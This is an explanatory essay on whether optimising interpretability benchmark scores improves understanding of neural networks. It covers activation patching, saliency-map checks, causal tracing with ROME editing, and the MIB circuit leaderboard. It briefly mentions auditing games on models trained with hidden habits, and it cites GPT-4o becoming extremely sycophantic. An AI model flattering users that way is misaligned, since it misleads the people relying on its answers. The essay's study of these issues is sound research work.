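# Hill-climbing on interpretability benchmarks: what optimising the scores does and does not teach about models

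## Interpretability methods and how they are scored

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their behaviour. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure automatically changes a little at a time to improve the outputs. Engineers write the training procedure but not the steps that the finished network carries out, and they almost never know what those steps are. Interpretability researchers try to work them out, some out of scientific curiosity and some in the hope of catching dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

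Some interpretability researchers now improve their methods by hill-climbing, as machine learning engineers do. They choose a numerical score for a method, change the method, keep the changes that raise the score, and repeat. This helps interpretability only if higher scores go with a better understanding of models, and whether they do depends on the details of the methods and the scores.

### The parts of a model

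Most of this work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. A component is a part of the network, such as a layer block, a single dimension of an activation, or an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still study because it takes little compute to run, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

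*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) points out that activations are trivial to record but hard to interpret. A single dimension often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in activations that they take to represent one concept each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, is either active or inactive on a given input, and researchers hope that each one matches a feature.

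A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse requests more often. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers think performs a task.

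A probe can detect information that the network never uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the network. The standard intervention is activation patching.

### Activation patching on one sentence

The correct way to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". A language model assigns every possible next token a raw score called a logit, and the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" measures how strongly the model favours the correct name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured this logit difference on 100,000 such sentences in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, and it gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

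To test whether four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass later heads information about which name to avoid, Wang and colleagues used a counterfactual input, a changed version of the sentence in which Mary does the giving and "John" becomes the right answer. They ran the model on this input and saved the four heads' outputs. Then they ran it on the original sentence, but overwrote those heads' outputs with the saved values and let everything downstream recompute. Across many sentences, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary", although the text still called for "Mary".

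Other counterfactual inputs show what the heads carry. With random new names in the same places, the logit difference fell only to 2.45. With the two names swapped in the first clause and the same person still giving, it fell to −0.99. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits all their variants well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × *p* + 0.99 × *t*

Here *p* is +1 if the patched-in outputs carry the original position of the repeated name and −1 if they carry the other position. The value *t* is +1 if they carry the original repeated name, 0 if they carry an unrelated name and −1 if they carry the other name in the sentence. So the heads mostly pass on the repeated name's position, and to a lesser degree which name it was.

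Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces only the difference between the two inputs. This limit affects every score built on patching. For example, if two prompts ask which country a national leader leads and differ only in the leader named, patching will find the components that deal with the particular leader. It will miss the components that make the answer a country, because both prompts need them.

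The direction of the patch matters too. Copying activations from the intact run into the changed run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give very different results. Munigety closed the whole gap in this task by patching one head in layer 9 (a recovery of 1.02, where 1 is complete), and recovery was still 0.96 on reworded prompts. Yet when Wang and colleagues switched off that head and the two others that do the same job, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

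### Four kinds of proxy

After an experiment like this, a researcher proposes an explanation for the effects. Training produces a mechanism but no description of it, so, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?*, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown and an explanation cannot be checked directly. A fluent explanation can still be wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which persuade people, from faithful ones, which match what the model computes. Because researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, they use measurable scores, called proxy metrics, in its place. Most of these fall into four kinds.

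One kind of score measures how well an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the two-name task. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's performance. Researchers usually call this kind of score faithfulness, though each benchmark defines its own version. The circuit benchmark MIB ranks methods on one version, and SAE researchers similarly check how well a model performs when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. An explanation can score well and still describe the wrong mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same output.

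Another kind of evaluation tests whether a method recovers an answer that the experimenters planted, so they know the ground truth. Sharkey and colleagues describe networks whose weights come from compiling a known program, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) constructs test cases with known explanations for tabular and time-series data. With language models, researchers more often train a model to have a hidden habit or secret, which makes it a "model organism", and ask investigators to discover it in an auditing game. It remains uncertain whether planted mechanisms resemble the ones that ordinary training produces.

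A third approach scores an explanation by how well it predicts new cases. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, the language model Gemma-3-27B was asked about a short script and misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. If the parameter names "max" and "min" misled it, neutral names should prevent the error, and with the names "a" and "b" the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The researchers collected thousands of such experiments on behaviours that arose naturally, then asked an AI agent to predict the outcomes with and without interpretability tools. None of the three tools they tried, including SAEs, improved the predictions, even though the same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games. The researchers suspect that a planted habit is easy to notice because it shows up in activations as something foreign to the prompt, whereas the cause of a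 natural behaviour is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt.

An explanation that predicts very little can still get a perfect prediction score, so *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) reports how informative an explanation is alongside how often its predictions hold. An explanation can also correctly predict how a model responds to prompts without making any claim about the model's internals.

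Finally, a method can be scored on whether it helps with a practical task, such as debugging a classifier or removing a piece of knowledge, and whether it beats a baseline, meaning a simple existing method. Sharkey and colleagues treat a fair comparison with baselines, on tasks nobody has cherry-picked, as the highest standard, and judged in early 2025 that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful by it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, was more optimistic about engineering, citing improved model architectures that grew out of studying attention heads, but could not name a success for safety. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without analysing circuits or activations. Practical success is strong evidence that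 a tool is useful, but the tool can work for reasons that its makers have misunderstood.

Even scores of the same kind can conflict. Suppose an explanation claims that certain words in a text drove a classifier's decision. Sufficiency measures whether the decision stays the same when only those words are kept, and comprehensiveness measures whether it changes when they are deleted. If a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word alone would produce the same decision, an explanation that names only "superb" scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures, and a third in common use, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves room for different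 measures, so the choice of score partly decides what counts as a good explanation. A large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, finds that the field has no widely accepted standards and proposes grading interpretability methods on five separate dimensions, including stability across random seeds and usefulness to human readers.

### Benchmarks and Goodhart's law

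Hill-climbing has a good record in ordinary machine learning. A benchmark consists of a shared task and dataset, with a test set that developers hold out from training so that a system cannot score well by memorising the answers. A leaderboard ranks the results. Researchers who disagree about theory can still agree about which system did better, and small improvements add up.

The number that language-model developers trust most is prediction loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The text itself supplies the correct answers, fresh text is plentiful, and the only general way to get a low loss on text the model has never seen is to predict it well. Here the score very nearly is the goal, so developers can push on it hard with little harm. (It is still a proxy for usefulness or safety, and a test set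 that leaks into the training data spoils it like any other.)

Most scores are imperfect proxies for their goals. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. The familiar general version, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces to Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results showing that the effect of selecting ever more extreme scores depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy are relative to extreme values of the true goal. If extreme values of the goal are more common, optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the highest scores come increasingly from error, and further optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful.

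The two-name circuit shows how this could happen in interpretability. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naïve one that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. The naïve circuit's logit difference was 0.1 away from the full model's, while the fuller circuit's was 0.46 away. They call the two comparable, but at face value the naïve circuit is better. Nobody was optimising the score, but anyone who was would have had a reason to drop heads that the model uses.

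Wang and colleagues exposed the problem by switching off the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. When they chose heads at random, the naïve circuit's behaviour soon diverged from the model's, while the fuller circuit's stayed close. When they searched for the choices that produced the largest gap, the fuller circuit diverged too, by as much as 87% of the original logit difference.

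### A working test of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. A slightly stricter test is more useful for judging scores. An account of a model shows understanding if it predicts how the model responds to interventions or inputs that were not used to develop the account, and if the same predictions fail for a network that lacks the mechanism.

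Wang and colleagues provide an example of the predictive half. In their account, the model identifies the wrong name by detecting that it occurs twice. Repeating the right name as well should therefore make the model choose the wrong one more often. When they inserted a short sentence about Mary, the right name, before the final clause, the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John, the wrong name, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. The success is modest, since Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on them.

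Requiring a method to fail on the wrong network guards against methods that would find something in any network. If a method reports equally convincing features in a trained model and in a copy with random, untrained weights, its score reflects the method's flexibility. This comparison is called a random control, and it often takes little compute.

The test cannot show that an account is the only one that fits. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team reverse-engineered the algorithm, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete. The test also does not measure how much of a model an account covers or whether a person can follow it. A rough hypothesis may still be worth having even if it predicts nothing yet.

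Four questions apply to any interpretability score that people have worked to raise: what exactly rose, what people learned about models as a result, how the score could have risen without anyone learning this, and which check exposed the difference between a higher score and better understanding.

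## Early localisation scores: image attributions and stored facts

Localisation means finding which parts of an input or a network are responsible for a behaviour. Researchers scored localisation methods for image classifiers in the 2010s and for facts stored in language models from 2022. In both cases, control experiments later showed that a method could score well without finding the correct location.

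### Deletion scores

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each pixel of an image or word of a text by how much it mattered to a model's decision. The simplest map uses the gradient, which is how fast the score of the predicted class changes as a pixel changes. Guided Backprop does the same calculation but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients at a series of images between a black image and the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image.

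Nobody has the correct map to compare these with, so researchers scored them by deletion. Shanklin and colleagues set out a prominent version, which Samek and colleagues published in 2017:

1. Record the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class.
2. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by the map.
3. Replace the pixels of the top-ranked square with random values, then those of the next square, and so on, recording the probability each time.
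4. Average the drops from the original probability, counting the untouched image as a drop of zero.

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3 over two deletions, the score is (0 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3. A better map should rank the important squares higher and so get a higher score.

The flaw is that a photograph with squares of noise in it looks like nothing in the training data, so the probability may drop because the classifier lost important information or only because the image is strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier, a standard ResNet-50 network, was right on 76.68% of test photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks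 that they trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information was still there but the original network could not use it.

They also built a small artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. When they deleted the useless features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking would have counted as informative under a deletion score.

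### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a replacement test, remove-and-retrain. They computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained new networks from scratch on the modified images and measured their accuracy. If a map ranks the pixels that matter highest, the new networks should do badly. The test requires a lot of computation. Covering 18 ranking methods and three image collections took 540 modified datasets, with five networks trained on each.

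They included two controls that don't use the model: a random ranking of pixels and an edge detector, a simple filter that highlights sharp changes in brightness. The results below are for ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed, and lower numbers are better for the map.

| Ranking method | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
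| Guided Backprop | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than random here and on the other two image collections, except that Guided Backprop was slightly better than random when only 10% of pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random either, despite taking many times the computation. Two variants of it, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, won by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues did not know why this helped so much. Squaring a single map gave only a small gain.

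They did notice that the two winners tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. This probably accounts for part of the gap. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a new network can often compensate for scattered missing pixels but not for a missing object. In 2021, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* tested this idea directly. Its own method scored slightly below two rivals on remove-and-retrain, and smoothing its maps was enough to bring it level with them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the score has a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are. Blurring the maps could therefore raise the score without revealing anything about the network.

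### Scrambling the network

Deletion and retraining both test whether a map picks out informative pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a more basic test of whether the map depends on the trained model at all. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back. At each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. In a second check, they trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy passed 95%. These networks can only have memorised their examples, so if maps explain what a network learned about digits or clothing, they should look different for these networks than for ones trained on the true labels.

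Plain gradients and GradCAM, a coarser method that works from the network's last convolutional layer, changed as they should. Guided Backprop and a hybrid of it with GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many stages of randomisation and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues traced what remained to the formula, which in effect multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image stays visible whatever the gradient is.

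They also ran an edge detector on the same photographs, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. People had been choosing methods partly because the maps looked sensible, but a map that only traces an object's edges also looks sensible.

This check can only reject methods, since a procedure that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass it. Plain gradients passed, yet they did worse than random on remove-and-retrain. Guided Backprop's output barely depends on the model's weights, yet applying SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad to it gave the best remove-and-retrain results on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. Accuracy fell to about 5%, compared with 38% for random removal. One explanation is that remove-and-retrain measures where the information about the label lies in a photograph, which is not quite the same as what a particular network used. Hooker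 and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained networks are not the one being explained, but argue that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original network too.

Researchers soon began designing methods to pass the weight randomisation check. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified existing methods so that the outline of the object disappears when the weights are random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the images used. On images made to contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. Researchers still run the original check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), and it remains an easy way to detect a method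 whose maps don't depend on the model.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Language models complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where in the network such facts are stored. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. The first run processes the sentence normally and saves all the activations. The second adds random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation, at one layer and one token. The tracing score is the recovery this produces:

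tracing effect = P(Seattle, noisy run with one activation restored) − P(Seattle, noisy run)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately, and little came from attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the sentence.

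They tested this by rewriting facts, with a method called ROME. It treats one weight matrix *W* in an MLP as a lookup table that turns a key vector *k*, representing the subject, into a value vector *v*, representing what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the key over several texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally it changes the matrix:

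new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C* records which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it minimises the disturbance to other stored facts.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. It checks whether the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one, whether it still does when the prompt is reworded, and whether similar subjects keep their true answers. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's combined score was 89.2, and the next best method's was 66.9. Ordinary fine-tuning inserted every statement, but similar subjects kept their true answers in only 40.4% of cases, compared with 75.4% for ROME and 78.1% before any edit. When the researchers tried ROME at every layer and token, it worked best in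 the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly the location that tracing had identified. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

That comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing finds where each individual fact is stored, a fact with a strong trace at layer 6, for example, should be easier to edit there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gets right. They measured edit success as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible.

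The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. A further analysis measured how much of the variation in edit success each piece of information explains.

| Information used | Variation in ROME's success explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

One reason for caution is that ROME worked at almost every layer, which left tracing little variation to explain. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But the result held when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis in conditions where this matters less, using four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect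 never contributed more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest link between tracing and editing success appeared in an artificial task that copies the design of tracing, where the edit has to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject. Even there, always picking the same early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the trace to choose one.

One reply, which Hase and colleagues make themselves, is that locating a fact and editing it are different problems. Tracing is meant to find where the information is as the model processes a sentence, while editing requires finding where a change would best alter the answer. Since layers add to a running total, a strong enough change in one layer can override what others contribute. Tracing may therefore be right about where the information is. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could hold any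 fact equally well, which fits the finding that many layers are editable. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a more specific explanation, arguing that edits of ROME's type should exist in any MLP layer between two components that pass the information along, whether or not that layer recalls the fact.

I find no way to accept this reply and keep the original argument intact.

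If editing layers that do not store a fact can still change it, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored, and ROME's high benchmark score cannot confirm the tracing result.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. Earlier work had used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, and had made the model more truthful by steering those heads. The same kind of steering worked much worse on random sets of 16 heads, which seemed to support the location. Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best edit at each location. With these stronger edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as adjusting the whole model. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, 5 were enough on their own. The first comparison with random heads had mainly shown that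 the steering method suited the selected heads.

Later work supports a modest version of the tracing result. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing again pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and edits worked best at that token. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them. Tracing looks unreliable for locating a fact at a specific layer. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it put the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. Some researchers still select layers by tracing, as in *Moir* (2026), which uses it to pick a block of seven layers to edit in each of its models.

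### Eight definitions of faithfulness

Scores for attribution maps multiplied in the meantime, and they often disagreed. In their 2026 analysis, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight of them in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to try, which model responses count in favour of the explanation, and how to combine the results. Some of the eight test whether the numbers in a map predict how much the output changes. Others, including the 2017 deletion score, test whether altering the highlighted features changes the output. The rest test whether the highlighted features are enough to sustain the output, or whether the output stays the same when everything else changes.

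The proof that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse a ranking uses a small example. A model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Explanation A marks features 2 and 3 as important, and explanation B marks features 3 and 4.

| Explanation | Score with only the named features | Score with the named features removed |
|---|---|---|
| A (features 2 and 3) | 7 | 5 |
| B (features 3 and 4) | 6 | 1 |

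A is better on sufficiency, with 7 against B's 6, but B is better on comprehensiveness, because removing its features causes a 19-point drop, compared with 15 for A. Both measurements are exact, so more careful measurement would not settle which is better.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" names an incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model. Everyone agrees that the explanation should be accurate, but a list of important features can be read in different ways, and people have to choose a reading based on what the explanation is for. Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common attribution method gives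 the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either named factor would. An applicant whose credit use was misreported would have no prompt to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues' argument covers only scores that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, which excludes remove-and-retrain and any test of the model's internal computation. Someone who thinks an explanation is faithful only if it matches that computation would reject all eight definitions of faithfulness, and choosing a purpose for the explanation would not resolve that disagreement over the concept itself.

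## Circuit discovery: competing on a faithfulness benchmark

Causal tracing identifies important places in a network one at a time, while a circuit should include every part that helps perform a task. Wang and colleagues assembled their circuit for the two-name task by hand, using many patching experiments. Researchers have since written algorithms that propose circuits automatically, and in 2025 a public leaderboard opened where they can compete to find the most faithful ones.

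### Scoring the edges

These algorithms treat a network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one node to a later node that reads its output. Since a node can read from every node in earlier layers, even a small model has far more edges than nodes. The usual procedure is:

1. Give every edge a score for how much it matters to the task.
2. Keep the highest-scoring edges, up to a chosen size such as 1% of the total.
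3. Run the model on the original input, but send activations from a counterfactual input along all the other edges.

If the output stays about the same, the circuit is faithful in the sense that these benchmarks use.

The most direct way to score an edge is to patch it alone and measure the change in the logit difference. This takes at least one run of the model per edge, for every example. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from node *u* to node *v*, the formula is:

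estimated effect = (*a*ᵤ − *a*′ᵤ) · ∂*m*/∂*a*ᵥ

Here *a*ᵤ is the output of *u* on the original input, *a*′ᵤ is its output on the counterfactual input, and *m* is the logit difference. The last term is the gradient, or how fast *m* changes as the input to *v* changes. If the two outputs of *u* differ by 0.5 in a single dimension, and *m* rises by 2 per unit in that dimension, the estimated effect is 1. One run on each input and one backward pass for the gradients are enough to estimate the effect of every edge, however many there are.

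The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the two values, but it often varies. If *m* is flat near the original value and drops steeply further away, EAP gives an important edge a score near zero. EAP-IG reduces this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two values, as Integrated Gradients does for images. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, blends the two inputs at the start of the network and lets the network compute everything after that. Another, EAP-IG-activations, blends the activations separately at each layer.

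| Method | Runs of the model per example |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | Proportional to the number of edges |
| EAP | A small fixed number |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Proportional to the number of blending steps, often 5 |
| EAP-IG-activations | Proportional to steps times layers, or 60 for GPT-2 small |

EAP-IG has become a standard choice, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, recommends it as the default. The main alternative is to learn which edges to keep. Each edge gets an adjustable value between "keep" and "patch", and training penalises both departures from the full model's output and the number of edges kept. These mask methods account for how edges interact, but they need more computation or memory.

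### Two scores for a circuit method

Researchers used to test each new method in their own way, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that fixes the tasks, models and counterfactual inputs. One of its two tracks ranks methods for finding circuits, and the other concerns single variables inside activations.

The circuit track has four tasks. Two had been studied heavily. These are the two-name task, and adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits. The other two had hardly been studied at all. In one, the model reads what colour an object is and then answers a multiple-choice question about that colour. The other uses school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a hard set. Mueller and colleagues wanted both well-studied and little-studied tasks, partly because repeated work on the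 same tasks can lead to hill-climbing on a narrow set of examples.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark pairs each model only with tasks it performs well, so GPT-2 small is paired only with the two-name task. Entrants develop methods on public data and upload either edge scores or nine circuits of increasing size. The organisers compute the leaderboard results on a private test set. In the two-name task, the private sentences contain names and objects that never appear in the public data. Entrants can still adapt a method to these particular tasks and models.

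The benchmark measures the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* as:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

∅ is the empty circuit, in which every edge carries counterfactual activations. If the logit difference is 3 for the full network, −1 for the empty circuit and 2 for the proposed circuit, then *f* is 3/4. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full network's logit difference.

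Mueller and colleagues noticed that people used the word "faithfulness" for two aims. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted every component that affects the task, including those that hurt performance. They therefore defined two scores, both calculated from *f* at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under *f*, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between *f* and 1, and lower is better.

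A simplified example with four sizes shows how the scores can disagree.

| Fraction of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* for method A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| *f* for method B | 0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average height at its two ends:

- CPR for A = 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.925
- CPR for B = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.28

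For CMD, the heights are the distances from 1, which are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0 for A and 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for B:

- CMD for A = 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075
- CMD for B = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.38

B wins on CPR and A wins on CMD.

A circuit can outscore the whole network by leaving out components that push against the right answer, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 3.20 for EAP-IG-inputs on the two-name task with Gemma-2, which means that, averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits moved the logit difference more than three times as far from the empty circuit's value as the full model did. These circuits may be useful for finding the parts that help with the task, but they do not reproduce the model's behaviour well.

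The same method has a CMD of only 0.04 on this task, but the two leaderboard scores come from different circuits. For CPR, MIB keeps the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD it keeps those with the largest absolute scores, including strongly harmful ones. For any one set of circuits, CMD must be at least the difference between CPR and 1, because the average distance from 1 cannot be smaller than the distance of the average from 1. The circuits behind the CPR of 3.20 would therefore have a CMD of at least 2.20, whereas random circuits get 0.69.

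Both scores also weight very large circuits heavily. The interval from half the edges to all of them makes up half of the area, although few people would call 60% of a network a circuit. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole network would get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which is about what random circuits get.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. Three teams entered a total of eight methods in the circuit track.

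Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Their best entry averaged the edge scores from EAP, the two versions of EAP-IG and a mask method that started from EAP-IG's scores. Across three model-task pairs, it had an average CPR of 1.83 on the private test set, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs, and both had an average CMD of 0.03. The researchers tuned the mask method to minimise CMD minus CPR on the validation data. Because good methods differ by tenths in CPR but only hundredths in CMD, this objective mostly rewards CPR, the measure that improved.

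Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they selected edges. An edge could score positive on one sample of the training data and negative on another, so their filter estimates each edge's score on ten resampled datasets and drops the edges whose sign is uncertain. On the validation data, this raised CPR in all six pairs of model and task. It made CMD worse in four of the six, and for Qwen-2.5 on the two-name task CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28. They also tried reserving part of the circuit for edges with positive scores. This often helped CMD, but they had to tune the proportion separately for each model and task.

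Their third change, which produced the most informative result, was to build circuits with integer programming. Connected circuits are usually built greedily, by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the best edge that connects to what is already there. Integer programming instead searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. It found sets with much higher totals, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the edge scores are inaccurate. Another possible reason is that the effects of edges aren't additive. If two edges carry the same information, patching either one alone changes little, so both get low scores even though the model needs at least one of them. In either case, total edge score is a proxy that people can optimise much further without getting a better circuit.

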